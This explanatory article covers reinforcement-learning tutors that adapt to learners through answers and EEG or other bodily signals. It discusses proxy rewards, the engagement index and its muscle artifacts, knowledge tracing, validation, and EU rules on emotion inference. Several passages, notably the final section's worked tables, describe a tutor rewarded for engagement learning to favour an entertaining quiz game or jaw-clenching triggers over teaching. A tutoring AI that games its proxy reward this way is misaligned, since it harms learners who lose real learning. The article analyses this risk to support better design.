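# Reinforcement learning tutors that adapt to the learner's state, and the risk of optimising engagement instead of learning

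## How a tutor can learn from the learner, and why it needs a substitute for learning

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that teaches one person at a time and adapts its teaching to what that person does. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and comes to favour the actions that bring higher numbers. A reinforcement learning tutor uses this method to learn from experience with learners when to set a harder problem, give a hint or suggest a break. Some of these tutors use answers and response times. Others add physiological signals such as gaze, heart rate or the electrical activity of the brain, which electrodes on the scalp record as an electroencephalogram (EEG).

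A school wants its pupils to know the material next month, but nobody can measure that during the lesson. Designers therefore reward the program for something they can measure immediately, such as a right answer or a sign of attention. How well these tutors work depends largely on how closely this substitute measure, called a proxy, follows learning.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a pupil solving equations has worked slowly and got the last two wrong. The tutor applies its current rule to this record and chooses a hint rather than a harder problem or a break. The pupil gets the next equation right. The tutor turns this result into a number and adjusts its rule to make hints slightly more likely for pupils with a similar record. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the tutor's action changes the signal it uses to choose its next action.

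Each part has a technical name, which is easier to follow with a working system as an example. In *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, Yuh and Jain (2026) taught 40 people to land a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using a throttle and joystick.

The *state* is the set of facts about the learner at a given moment that matter for teaching. Yuh and Jain track self-confidence, workload (how much of the learner's working memory the task uses) and stage of skill. Each has three levels, so there are 27 possible states.

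The tutor cannot see any of these directly. It has *observations*, information that the policy may use when it chooses. Learners rate their own confidence and workload from 0 to 100, and a classifier estimates their stage from the drone's flight path. *IntelliCode* (2025), which describes the design of a tutor built on large language models, defines observations as "partial, noisy signals of state". Its examples are pass or fail, hints used, and time on task. A pass is a noisy signal because a pupil can pass by guessing.

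An *action* is anything the tutor may do. Here the tutor can switch an automatic co-pilot on or off for the next attempt and make the written feedback negative, neutral or positive, which gives six possible actions. The *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, and it can be written as a table with one line for each of the 27 states.

The *reward* is the number that training makes the policy increase. Yuh and Jain add up three parts:

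R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + α₃R₃

R₁ rewards confidence that matches the learner's actual skill, R₂ rewards a suitable workload, and R₃ rewards progress to a higher stage. The weights α set how much each part counts. The tutor uses workload and confidence as inputs and also earns reward for changing them.

To fill in the table, the program also has to trade reward now against reward later. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. In the standard form of the calculation, the value of taking action a in state s is

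Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where T is the probability that the learner moves from s to a new state s′, the sum runs over all the new states, and "max" takes the best action a′ available in each. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten attempts away keeps about 35% of its value; with γ at 0.5 it keeps a tenth of one per cent, and the tutor will almost never accept a poor attempt now for the sake of a better one later.

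Online learners can quit at any moment, so the tutor in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) replaces the usual fixed discount factor, γ, with an estimate of the probability that the learner will stay after the current exercise. A very hard exercise might teach the most and still score badly, because it lowers the chance of teaching anything afterwards. The tutor gets no reward for engagement itself, which matters only because future rewards depend on the learner staying.

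The last step is to update the values. A few landing attempts by one person are too little data to learn them from scratch, so Yuh and Jain start from a ready-made model of how learners change and let the program adjust only the weights α during the session. Systems with more users can pool their data. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used a *bandit* to find the best help for each of thousands of science questions. A bandit is a simpler algorithm that treats each choice separately instead of planning a sequence.

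### Two people in the loop

In most human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the human is a trainer who knows the task. The program learns from the trainer's feedback as well as from its environment. *CueLearner* (2025) lists several forms this feedback can take, including demonstrations, advice on particular actions and simple good-or-bad signals.

A tutoring system involves a learner as well as the teacher or designer who supervises it, and the learner is part of the program's environment. The program trains on the learner's answers, ratings and brain signals, although the learner may know less about the subject than anybody else involved. The teacher or designer chooses the goals, supplies the permitted actions and steps in when the results look wrong. In the system that Schmucker and colleagues studied, subject experts wrote every hint, and the records of a million students determined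 which hint the program showed. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work for a tutor that Dutch high-school students use. Education experts wrote the basic teaching instructions and checked the 20 versions from which the program chooses, and the program was retrained daily on the students' conversations.

So the tutor learns from the learner's reactions, but someone else has chosen the reward that defines a good result. If that reward is badly chosen, the learner's reactions cannot correct it, however honest they are.

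### Practice scores and lasting learning

The idea of such a tutor dates back to 1960. That year Ronald Howard published a founding text on Markov decision processes, the formal scheme of states, actions and rewards that Yuh and Jain still use. He also wrote a two-page paper, "Machine-Aided Learning", which proposed that computers could tailor the order of instruction to each student. Liu (1960) took up the subject in *A study in machine-aided learning*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by Howard. Richard Smallwood, another of Howard's students, tested a computed teaching policy on real students for a 1962 dissertation, apparently the first trial of its kind.

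A decade later, one of these experiments exposed the problem with quick rewards, though that was not its purpose. Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, gave 120 Stanford undergraduates about two hours of practice on 84 German words and tested them on all the words a week later. His model assumes that a word is unknown, known temporarily, or known more or less permanently. A student translates the word correctly in either of the known states, so a right answer in practice does not show which state it is in. The program estimated the probability of each state from the student's record and picked the displayed word most likely to become permanent knowledge on that trial. One version treated all words as equally hard, and another gave each word its own difficulty. For comparison, some students chose their own words and others got them in random order.

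| How the next word was chosen | Rank by right answers in practice | Right answers a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1st | 38% |
| Model, all words equally hard | 2nd | 54% |
| Student's own choice | 3rd | 58% |
| Model, each word with its own difficulty | 4th | 79% |

The ranking reversed completely. A program rewarded for practice scores would have chosen random order, the worst of the four, and with more freedom it might well have kept presenting words the student already knew. As Atkinson recognised, the reversal arose partly because the model kept selecting words that students had not mastered, so their practice scores came from harder material.

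Other experiments rule out that explanation by giving everyone the same material. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of these experiments. It defines learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or right after it. In one experiment, students learned to calculate the volumes of four solids. Students who finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next solved more during practice, but those who worked through the same problems in mixed order solved more a week later.

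Sometimes the quick measure misses a difference in learning. Soderstrom and Bjork also describe high school students who studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes in one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups did equally well on an immediate test, but the second group remembered more after seven days. A *learning gain*, the rise in score from a test before teaching to a test after it, therefore needs to be reported with the timing of the second test. Only a delayed gain, from a test days or weeks later, would have shown the difference between these two schedules.

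Learners' own judgements are also an unreliable measure of learning. Soderstrom and Bjork found that people tend to judge how much they have learned by how well they do in practice, so they can come to prefer the less effective method. A tutor trained on learners' ratings of a lesson is likely to pick up the same preference.

### The pull of engagement

Engagement seems a plausible substitute for learning, since an inattentive pupil will learn little from even a perfect lesson. In *School Engagement*, Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris (2004) divided the research on engagement into three parts. Behavioural engagement is participation, such as doing the work, persisting and asking questions. Emotional engagement is how the learner feels about the work and the people around it, such as interest, boredom or anxiety. Cognitive engagement is investment in understanding, including the willingness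 to work at difficult ideas.

These kinds of engagement don't always occur together. A pupil may finish every exercise while bored, or be fascinated and finish none. Fredricks and colleagues complained that researchers counted effort as both behavioural and cognitive engagement without separating effort to get the work done from effort to understand it. A tutor needs to make that distinction. According to *Brief but Impactful* (2026), a study of human tutors who support pupils working with software, tutoring systems often measure engagement by the steps a pupil completes accurately. This measure mixes behaviour with practice performance and leaves out feelings.

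Brain signals seemed to offer a more direct measure, and the first closed loop to use them came from aviation. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, wanted to know how much of a flight deck to automate without letting the crew's attention lapse. Their computer switched a task between manual and automatic control according to an EEG index of engagement. When the index rose, the automation took over the task, and when it fell, the person took it back, which kept engagement from drifting far in either direction. They tested each candidate index by checking that the loop stayed stable under this rule and became unstable when the rule was reversed. The best index was power in the beta frequency band divided by the sum of power in the alpha and theta bands.

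That is evidence that the index responds to whether a person is doing the task or watching it, but not evidence about teaching. The experiment had only six subjects, which Freeman (1995) pointed out in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* before repeating it with 36. Freeman's system updated the index every two seconds, and people tracked a target slightly better under the steadying loop (a mean error of 11.07 against 12.03, from the 18 people with usable data). The study measured performance only during the task, with no later test. Pope's loop also used a fixed rule that kept engagement within bounds. A reinforcement learning tutor with the index as its reward would have no upper bound on engagement unless its designers added one.

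The equipment has since become cheaper, and a browser and a headband are now enough. *NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot tutor that computes the wearer's engagement once a second and adjusts the complexity and tone of its explanations in response. Among 24 participants, engagement was higher than with an ordinary chatbot, both on the EEG and in their own reports, but short-term learning did not differ significantly. A sample of 24 could easily miss a modest learning benefit, but the result shows that higher measured engagement cannot be taken as proof of learning.

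Engagement is attractive as a signal for training a policy because it can be measured far more often than learning. At one reading a second, a half-hour lesson yields 1,800 measurements of engagement, while a test the following week yields one score. The program must divide credit for that score among all the earlier hints, problems and breaks, and whatever the learner did between the lesson and the test. Often there is no score at all. Chang and colleagues found that only 19% to 28% of conversations led to formal exercises, depending on the version of their tutor. They therefore had a language model grade each conversation on 14 yes-or-no features of good teaching and trained on that grade. Conversations that led to exercises scored higher on average (0.599 against 0.560), so the grade is weakly linked to going on to practise, but this doesn't show whether it is linked to what students retain.

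Some designs give little weight to the choice of proxy. The tutor in *Toward Generalized Autonomous Agents* (2025) may earn reward for improvements in performance, engagement "or any other desired metrics". In *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, a history of adaptive training, Tripathi and Kapralos (2026) warn against this looseness because a reinforcement learning policy optimises whatever signal it receives, and if that signal reflects surface behaviour, the measured outcome can improve while understanding does not.

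Yet without any proxy, most tutors would have nothing to train on, and a quick signal can be a good one. The designers whom Schmucker and colleagues interviewed named knowledge and engagement as their main goals, but the system could observe neither, so the researchers tried several substitutes from the students' logs. Scores for the whole session varied so much between students that, even with all that data, the program had difficulty identifying the best hint from them. For the average question, it did better when trained on whether the student's second attempt was right, a much quicker signal, and this also raised success over the whole session. For some questions, however, the help that most improved the second attempt was not the best help for later questions. The final reward gave a weight of 0.4 to the second attempt and 0.6 to an estimate of ability from the whole session.

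All of those measures come from the practice session, so they cannot show what the students knew a month later. A tutor trained on a quick signal still teaches as long as the actions that raise the signal also raise the delayed score. That has to be true of the actions the tutor discovers in training as well as those its designers had in mind.

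## Measuring the learner's state

Errors can enter an estimate of the learner's state at every step between the sensor and the final number. The EEG engagement index is a good first example because readers can work through the calculation by hand and see where it goes wrong.

### From scalp voltage to an engagement score

NeuroChat, the chatbot tutor that Baradari and colleagues built, uses a consumer headband, the Muse 2, to measure voltage on the scalp 256 times a second at two places on the forehead and two behind the ears. Software keeps frequencies between 1 and 30 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), which removes slow drift and fast noise. Another filter removes 60 Hz mains hum.

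The software then cuts the signal into one-second pieces and uses a Fourier transform to work out how much power each piece contains at each frequency. It extracts the power in three bands: theta (4 to 7 Hz), alpha (7 to 11 Hz) and beta (11 to 20 Hz). Other laboratories draw these boundaries differently, and many extend beta to 30 Hz. The index is

E = β / (α + θ)

Beta power tends to rise when people work at a task, while alpha and theta tend to rise as they relax or tire. A single second of data is too noisy to act on, so NeuroChat averages the index over the preceding 15 seconds. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a review of such systems, gives 30 seconds as the typical window for measuring EEG power, with windows as short as 3 seconds where speed matters more. NeuroChat freezes the score when the learner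 starts typing a question, because typing movements spoil the signal. The chatbot therefore receives a score from the last few seconds the learner spent reading its previous reply.

Raw scores differ from person to person, so each session starts with a calibration. The learner relaxes for two minutes, then spends two minutes on a word chain in which each word begins with the last letter of the one before (elephant, tiger). The lowest and highest scores from these tasks become the ends of that person's scale:

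scaled score = (E − E_min) / (E_max − E_min)

Take a learner whose power readings, in arbitrary units, are 6 for beta, 8 for alpha and 4 for theta. The index is 6 / (8 + 4) = 0.50. Now the learner tenses the jaw, which adds 3 units to beta. The index rises to 9 / 12 = 0.75, although the learner's thinking has not changed. If the calibration ran from 0.30 to 0.80, the scaled score jumps from 0.40 to 0.90. Other changes can produce the same number, or move it in an unexpected direction:

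| Invented example | Beta | Alpha | Theta | Index | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reading | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Tense jaw | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Alpha falls by half | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Alpha falls slightly, theta rises more | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Averaging reduces the effect of a brief disturbance. Five seconds of jaw tension in a 15-second window would raise the scaled score to 0.57 rather than 0.90. But if a clench during calibration pushed the upper limit from 0.80 to 1.10, the ordinary reading of 0.50 would be scaled to 0.25 for the rest of the session.

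Calibration didn't put people on a common scale either. In NeuroChat's trial, differences between people still accounted for 36.5% of the variation in the calibrated scores. Baradari and colleagues corrected for this afterwards by rescaling each person's scores around that person's average for both sessions, which a tutor can't do during a lesson. They also dropped six of their 30 recruits because the EEG data was missing or too poor to use.

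### Muscle activity in the beta band

Muscles also produce electrical signals, which can mask the brain's at the scalp. Muthukumaraswamy (2013), in *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*, puts muscle activity at the temples at around 100 microvolts, while fast brain rhythms can measure less than 1 microvolt.

Goncharova, McFarland and colleagues (2003), in *EMG contamination of EEG*, mapped how far muscle signals spread across the scalp. They asked 25 adults to raise their eyebrows or clench their jaws at 15% of maximum effort, and recorded from 64 places on the scalp. Even this light effort left a detectable trace near the crown of the head, above 12 Hz on average and above 8 Hz in some people. The forehead muscle added most power at 20 to 30 Hz, often as a peak that looks like a genuine beta rhythm. Jaw muscles also seemed to add some alpha power at the temples,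 which would increase the ratio's denominator and reduce the effect in the example above. If the clench added 1 unit to alpha as well as 3 to beta, the index would rise to 0.69 instead of 0.75.

Head muscles stay partly active even at rest, as *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG* confirmed. The most direct way to measure how much this affects EEG is to paralyse the muscles. In *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022; not the Pope who introduced the engagement index) used recordings from six healthy volunteers before and during complete paralysis by a drug. Power between 13 and 30 Hz was about twice as high before paralysis, and the excess grew with distance from the crown. Muscle contamination is normally prominent at the forehead sites AF7, Fpz and AF8. The Muse 2 uses all three, two for measuring and one as its reference.

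NeuroChat probably avoids some of this muscle contamination. Its beta band stops at 20 Hz, roughly where ordinary recordings start to differ from those from paralysed people, and a constant level of muscle activity would raise both ends of the calibration scale and partly cancel out. But calibration cannot remove tension that comes and goes with the lesson. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) reports that electrical activity on the scalps of 98 people increased when they performed mental tasks, mostly because of muscle. The increase was unrelated to the difficulty of the task, but it was larger when the task involved moving the eyes or limbs. These measurements cover 30 to 100 Hz, above NeuroChat's filter, but the same muscles also produce some power at lower frequencies. A score could therefore rise because a page needs more scanning or because the learner frowns.

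Software can remove much of the contamination from beta. One method, independent component analysis, splits a recording into its likely sources so that an analyst can discard those that look like muscle activity. It worked well at nearly all sites in the paralysis comparison, but Pope, Lewis and colleagues recommend starting with at least 64 channels. A four-channel headband provides very little data for separating the sources.

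### Engagement, effort or overload

Even if the recording contained no muscle activity, the meaning of the index would be uncertain, most clearly because of theta power. The index treats theta as a sign of low engagement because drowsy people produce more of it. But theta also rises with mental effort, according to the research that Beauchemin, Charland and colleagues (2024) review in *Enhancing learning experiences*, which describes a tutor that adjusts its pace to the learner's mental load. As tasks get harder, theta increases mainly at the front of the head and alpha decreases mainly at the back. A learner who is holding more in mind can therefore get a lower engagement score, as in the last row of the table. Adusumilli, Giri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Preference vs. Performance* that measures built from theta and alpha are better read as workload than as engagement.

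*Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* lists studies that use the index to measure attention, vigilance, engagement or workload. In one study, on real flights, the index rose in difficult conditions, and people missed more of the sounds they were supposed to detect. Baradari and colleagues mention a similar finding from medical students working on a reasoning task, where engagement was highest among those who struggled. A tutor that treated a high reading as a good sign would keep teaching the same way to students who needed help.

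Changing the formula for an EEG engagement index doesn't establish what the index measures. *Assessment of the Psycho-Emotional State Induced by Open-Skill Sport Activity* computes 37 different indexes for people playing table tennis. Most of them distinguished play from rest, but this is an easy test because play differs from rest in movement and physical effort as well as engagement.

### Predicting workload from known difficulty

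A designer can fit a formula to tasks of known difficulty instead of choosing one in advance. Walter, Rosenstiel and colleagues (2017) did this in *Online EEG-Based Workload Adaptation of an Arithmetic Learning Environment*. Ten students each solved 240 addition problems while wearing an EEG cap. The researchers graded the problems on a scale called Q, which reflects the size of the numbers and whether the solver has to carry. It ran from 0.6 for sums like 1 + 1 to 7.2 for sums like 3721 + 1452. Students looked at each problem for five seconds before typing, and the researchers analysed only the EEG from those five seconds to avoid interference from typing movements.

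The model is a weighted sum:

predicted Q = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the power at one electrode and one frequency, and each b is a weight learned from the data. With 16 electrodes and a separate reading for every hertz, there are hundreds of inputs, many of them nearly identical. An ordinary fit would give some of them huge weights that happen to suit these ten students. Ridge regression prevents this by minimising the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a weight becomes large only if that reduces the errors by more than it increases the penalty. In the group's earlier work, predictions for people whose data had not been used to train the model had an average correlation of 0.82 with actual difficulty.

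Some of that success may come from the passage of time. The problems got steadily harder, so tiredness or anything else that built up over the session could have helped the model. Walter and colleagues knew this but kept the order because, in a random order, practice would have made a given problem feel easier late in the session than early on, and Q would no longer have stood for effort.

A more serious limitation is that the hardest problems (Q above 6), which none of the students could solve, produced EEG patterns similar to those of very easy problems. The students had most likely stopped trying. The researchers left these problems out when they trained the model, which improves the fit but doesn't help the tutor recognise a student who has given up.

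They then built the model into a tutor that taught addition in base eight, where 3 + 5 is written 10. The tutor averaged the predicted workload over six problems. If the average was below 0.8, it raised the difficulty of the next problem by 0.2, and if the average was above 3.5, it lowered the difficulty by 0.2. A learner who had given up would look underloaded and so get a harder problem.

The published results for the 13 users fit that pattern. Nine of them reached a difficulty of 6.6, which takes at least 23 increases from the starting level of 2. Each increase required a predicted workload below 0.8, a level at which everybody in the first experiment had solved every problem. Yet one of the nine was getting only 10% of the problems right, and the four users with the most right answers were the four who never reached 6.6. These figures show that the tutor kept raising the difficulty for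 people who were mostly failing, but they don't prove that the model misread people who had stopped trying, because harder problems lower anyone's score. On the final test, the group did about as well as users of a tutor driven by errors. A simple check of recent answers would distinguish low workload with right answers, which calls for a harder problem, from low workload with wrong answers, which usually doesn't.

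### Other signals and their delays

Each of the common alternatives to EEG has its own delay and its own sources of confusion.

| Signal | What it tracks | Approximate delay | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Bodily arousal, through the sweat glands | One to four seconds, with a slow recovery | Heat, movement, worries unrelated to the lesson |
| Heart rate and its variability | Arousal and effort | Seconds for the rate; a minute or more for variability | Posture, breathing, exercise, caffeine |
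| Gaze direction | Where the learner looks | A fraction of a second | Looking without thinking, poor calibration |
| Pupil size | Effort and arousal | About a second | Brightness of the screen and the room |
| Face on camera | Visible expression, head position | A fraction of a second | Lighting, culture, personal habit |
| Answers, hints and times | What the learner does in the task | One step or one problem | Guessing, outside help, different reasons for asking for a hint |

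Arousal in particular is hard to interpret because excitement and anxiety can produce similar sweat responses. A system that combines several signals also has to wait for the slowest one. *E3Sense* (Anupkrishnan, Sayar and colleagues, 2026) used sensors on the head to record EEG, eye movements and skin conductance. It summarised these signals in blocks of 10, 20 and 40 seconds respectively, then pooled the blocks over two minutes. This is fast enough for suggesting a break but too slow for choosing the next hint.

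Logs are slower and narrower than bodily signals, but they need no extra equipment and they record the task itself. They also allow a tutor to estimate what the learner knows, which none of the bodily signals measure directly.

### Estimating knowledge from answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill as either known or unknown and keeps an updated estimate of the probability that the learner knows it. Besides the starting probability, the model uses three numbers. The *slip rate* is the chance of a wrong answer from someone who knows the skill, and the *guess rate* is the chance of a right answer from someone who doesn't. The *learning rate* is the chance that an unknown skill becomes known after one step of practice.

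Suppose the tutor starts with a probability of 0.40 that a pupil can add fractions, with slip 0.10, guess 0.20 and learning rate 0.15. The pupil gets one right. Someone who knows the skill would do so 90% of the time and someone who doesn't 20% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The pupil may also have learned something from the attempt, so the tutor adds 15% of the remaining 0.25 to the probability, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79. A wrong answer would have cut the probability to 0.08, and the same adjustment for learning would have raised it to 0.22.

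*Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a tutor for logic proofs, with a separate estimate for each rule of logic. Its settings are far more cautious. The starting probability and learning rate are both 0.01, the guess rate is 0.30 and the slip rate is 0.10. One correct use of a rule raises its estimate to only about 0.04, and it takes four in a row to raise it above 0.5. The tutor compares the estimates with averages from 721 earlier students, giving extra weight to the rules that the current problem requires. Students ahead of the averages get a faulty proof to correct, and students behind them get a partly finished proof with hints.

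After one right answer, the estimate can be 0.79 or 0.04, depending on the chosen settings. But a designer can test the settings, because knowledge tracing also predicts how often pupils will answer correctly. With the fraction settings, a pupil at 0.79 should get the next problem right about 75% of the time. If pupils at that level get it right only half the time, the settings are wrong.

The model has limitations that better settings won't fix. Unlike Atkinson's vocabulary model, it has no state for temporary knowledge, and its standard form doesn't include forgetting. It also treats every error as evidence about knowledge, although Walter and colleagues point out that fatigue, a lapse of attention or loss of interest can cause a run of errors. This is the best argument for adding a bodily signal, because if the signal could reliably identify tiredness, the tutor could discount the errors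 that tiredness causes.

### What validation has to show

A designer who wants to use such a signal needs evidence that it tracks the intended state in this task, in this person and during learning, but studies rarely provide all of that evidence.

A classifier can be highly accurate without detecting the state it is said to detect. Adusumilli and colleagues taught 37 graduate students and recorded EEG from eight of them. Their classifier separated moments when the teaching format matched a student's stated preference (visual, auditory, reading or hands-on) from moments when it didn't. It was right 83% of the time with a research-grade device and 56% with a consumer headset, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers describe the difference as engagement, but the labels recorded only whether the format matched, and the students didn't rate their engagement during the lesson. Almost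 three quarters of the 37 students preferred hands-on work, so matched moments may often have involved more movement. Matching made no reliable difference to test scores.

The comparison of devices is weak too. Only four people wore each device, and each group was different, so differences between the people may explain some of the gap. Still, other evidence suggests caution about consumer equipment. In *Comparison of EEG Signal Spectral Characteristics Obtained with Consumer- and Research-Grade Devices*, none of three wearables fully matched a laboratory amplifier, even with people at rest. For one of them, a pair of headphones, agreement at the temples was fairly good for alpha power (a correlation of 0.72) but poor for theta (0.33), and the engagement index needs both.

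A signal that works on average may also fail for a new learner. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep learning methods, calls this a fundamental challenge. *FOCUS* (2026), a workload study with three tasks and 11 participants, notes that EEG patterns of workload vary with the person, the task and the setting. A fair test therefore uses different people for training and testing. If the same person's data appear in both, the model can score well by recognising patterns specific to that person.

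Anupkrishnan and colleagues ran the fairer test, in which 30 people watched educational videos and then rated their engagement in each segment on a five-level scale. For 15 people whose data was not used in training, the model's prediction fell within one level of the rating 75.0% of the time, with each level weighted equally. This measure is lenient, because a constant guess in the middle of the scale is within one level of three of the five possible ratings. Always guessing the most common rating scored 63.0%, so the sensors added 12 points. In a separate analysis of 18 people, giving the model each person's definition of engagement raised its score from 64.6% to 71.5%. Some people defined engagement as paying attention and others as understanding or enjoyment, so part of the model's error came from people rating different things.

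Validating the model during learning is the hardest part, because the same problem gets easier as the learner improves. Walter and colleagues could use problem difficulty as a measure of workload when everyone already knew how to add. When people were learning base eight, an easy sum was hard work at the start and routine by the end. The researchers therefore had no objective measure of workload for checking the model while the tutor was using it. A designer could get a partial check by occasionally asking learners to rate their effort, as Yuh and Jain did in their drone tutor, or by including problems the learner mastered long ago, whose difficulty should have stayed roughly constant.

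A signal that passes these tests may still be redundant. In *Utilizing Log-Based and Neurophysiological Measures to Understand Engagement and Learning*, Liu, Davidesco and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG and gaze from 56 high school students who watched short videos and solved chemistry problems with a tutor. They first predicted each student's final test score from their pre-test score. Adding data from the tutor's logs explained 26% more of the variation in final scores, mostly from the rates of errors and hint requests. Adding EEG and gaze did not significantly improve the predictions.

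EEG was better at predicting performance on individual problems, where alpha power at the front of the head predicted how many errors a student made. The signal may therefore help a tutor choose support for the current problem, even if it adds little to a forecast of the final score. The sample is small and the analysis preliminary, but the comparison rightly starts with what the logs can predict and then tests what the sensors add.

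### Whether a school may collect the signal

Using a signal can be unlawful even if the signal is valid. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which under the Act covers physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. This includes brain signals, heart rate and facial expressions, but not a list of right and wrong answers.

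The rules treat fatigue and attention differently. The Act's preamble does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a tutor that only detects tiredness and suggests a break should fall outside the ban. But the guidelines give emotion recognition that infers students' interest and attention as an example of a prohibited use in education, even though psychologists usually class attention as a cognitive state. They do allow eye tracking in an online exam if it only tracks where the candidate looks. Workload is harder to classify, and calling an engagement score "workload" would be a weak defence if the system used it to judge interest.

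Under the guidelines, this ban applies to a language app that reads emotions when a school requires students to use it, but not when people choose it for private study. The Act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, an exemption that can cover laboratory trials but not routine use in class.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban. Emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk under the Act, which imposes further duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties but left the ban on inferring emotions in education in place.

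Privacy is a concern even where the ban does not apply. Baradari and colleagues note that EEG can identify individuals, and their prototype processes the recordings in the learner's browser. But it sends the engagement score with each question to the company that runs the language model, so a school would need to account for that transfer too.

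## Deciding whether the signal is an observation or a reward

Once a designer has a valid and lawful signal, the most important design choice is whether to use it as an observation that guides the tutor's choices or as a reward that the tutor is trained to increase. The tutor will learn to teach differently in each case, even if the sensor, software and learner are the same.

### One signal, two objectives

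Let L be the learner's gain on a later test and e the engagement reading after each action. In both designs the tutor sees the latest reading, along with answers and response times, before it acts. A tutor that uses engagement only as an observation looks for the policy π that maximises

J_observation(π) = E[L]

where E[ ] means the average over learners and chance events. A tutor that earns reward for engagement maximises

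J_reward(π) = E[e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …]

The reading can influence the tutor's choices under both formulas, but only J_observation contains learning.

Suppose a tutor has three possible actions, with these invented effects:

| Action | Test points gained if attention is low | Test points gained if attention is high | Engagement reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problem | 1 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Worked example | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
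| Animated quiz game | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If attention is low half the time, a tutor with no sensor does best by setting the harder problem every time, which averages 3.5 points. A tutor that observes attention shows a worked example when it is low and sets the harder problem when it is high, averaging 4.5 points, 1 more than with no sensor. A tutor rewarded for the attention reading plays the game every time and averages 1 point, 2.5 fewer than with no sensor.

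A tutor that gets no reward for attention may still act to restore it. Suppose the tutor can also call a short break, which teaches nothing but turns low attention into high attention nine times out of ten, and that attention otherwise stays the same. If there is time for only one problem after the break, the tutor should skip it, because two worked examples yield 6 points and taking the break yields 5.7 on average. If there is time for two problems, taking the break yields 11.4 points on average, compared with 9 for three worked examples. Attention then has exactly as much value as the learning it makes possible. The tutor has to plan ahead to take account of that value, so a bandit, which considers only the immediate reward, would never call the break.

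The two designs also react differently to errors in the signal. If a clenched jaw produces a false high reading, a tutor that only observes the reading may set a harder problem at the wrong moment and lose two points. A tutor rewarded for high readings will learn to favour whatever makes learners clench their jaws. If the reading is unrelated to learning, a tutor that observes it but is trained on test scores can learn to ignore it, given enough data.

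### What the tutor can earn reward for

Keeping engagement out of the reward still leaves the designer to decide what to put in. Each of the usual candidates has a drawback.

| Reward | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a delayed test | Closest to the real goal | One number per learner, days late, and hard to trace to particular actions |
| Quiz during or just after the lesson | Quick, cheap and about the subject | Counts temporary knowledge; favours easy questions |
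| Estimated gain in mastery | Available at every step; can allow for forgetting | Depends on the accuracy of the learner model |
| Learner's rating | Can reveal frustration or interest that answers miss | Favours lessons that feel easy |
| Engagement, as high as possible | Frequent readings without interrupting the lesson | Rewards anything that raises the reading, without limit |
| Engagement or workload within a band | No benefit from pushing the reading ever higher | Somebody must set the band, and the tutor can stay in it without teaching |
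| Weighted sum of several rewards | Can balance several goals | A gain on one goal can hide a loss on another |

*Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Shen, 2018) compared a delayed reward with a quicker one in a classroom trial of a logic tutor for undergraduates. The tutor decides whether to show each problem as a worked example or have the student solve it. The training data came from 306 earlier students, for whom the tutor had made this choice at random. Each of the course's six levels ends with a problem that students solve without help, which gives a level score. The policy with the quicker reward earned the change in score since the previous level at each level. The policy with the delayed reward earned the difference between the scores for levels six and one.

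If a student scores 40, 55, 50, 70, 75 and 80, the immediate rewards are +15, −5, +20, +5 and +5. These add up to 40, the same as the delayed reward, so the two differ only in when they arrive. With the delayed reward, discounting leaves little evidence of whether an early decision was good.

The resulting policies were nearly opposites. The program trained on quick rewards chose a worked example in 65 of the 86 situations its policy covered, while the one trained on the delayed reward chose problem solving in 48 of 66. Among the 94 students who finished the trial, scores on a later class exam did not differ significantly between either policy and random choice. Among students who had worked more slowly on the first level, Shen found a benefit from the quick-reward policy but none from the delayed-reward policy. This is weak evidence, because Shen divided the students after the fact, and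 in the previous experiment the faster half benefited instead.

A reward that arrives quickly works well only if it measures the right thing. Shen also reviews older tutors that were rewarded for saving students time. One, which taught database design, saved time, but its students knew no more at the end than those who used a version without reinforcement learning.

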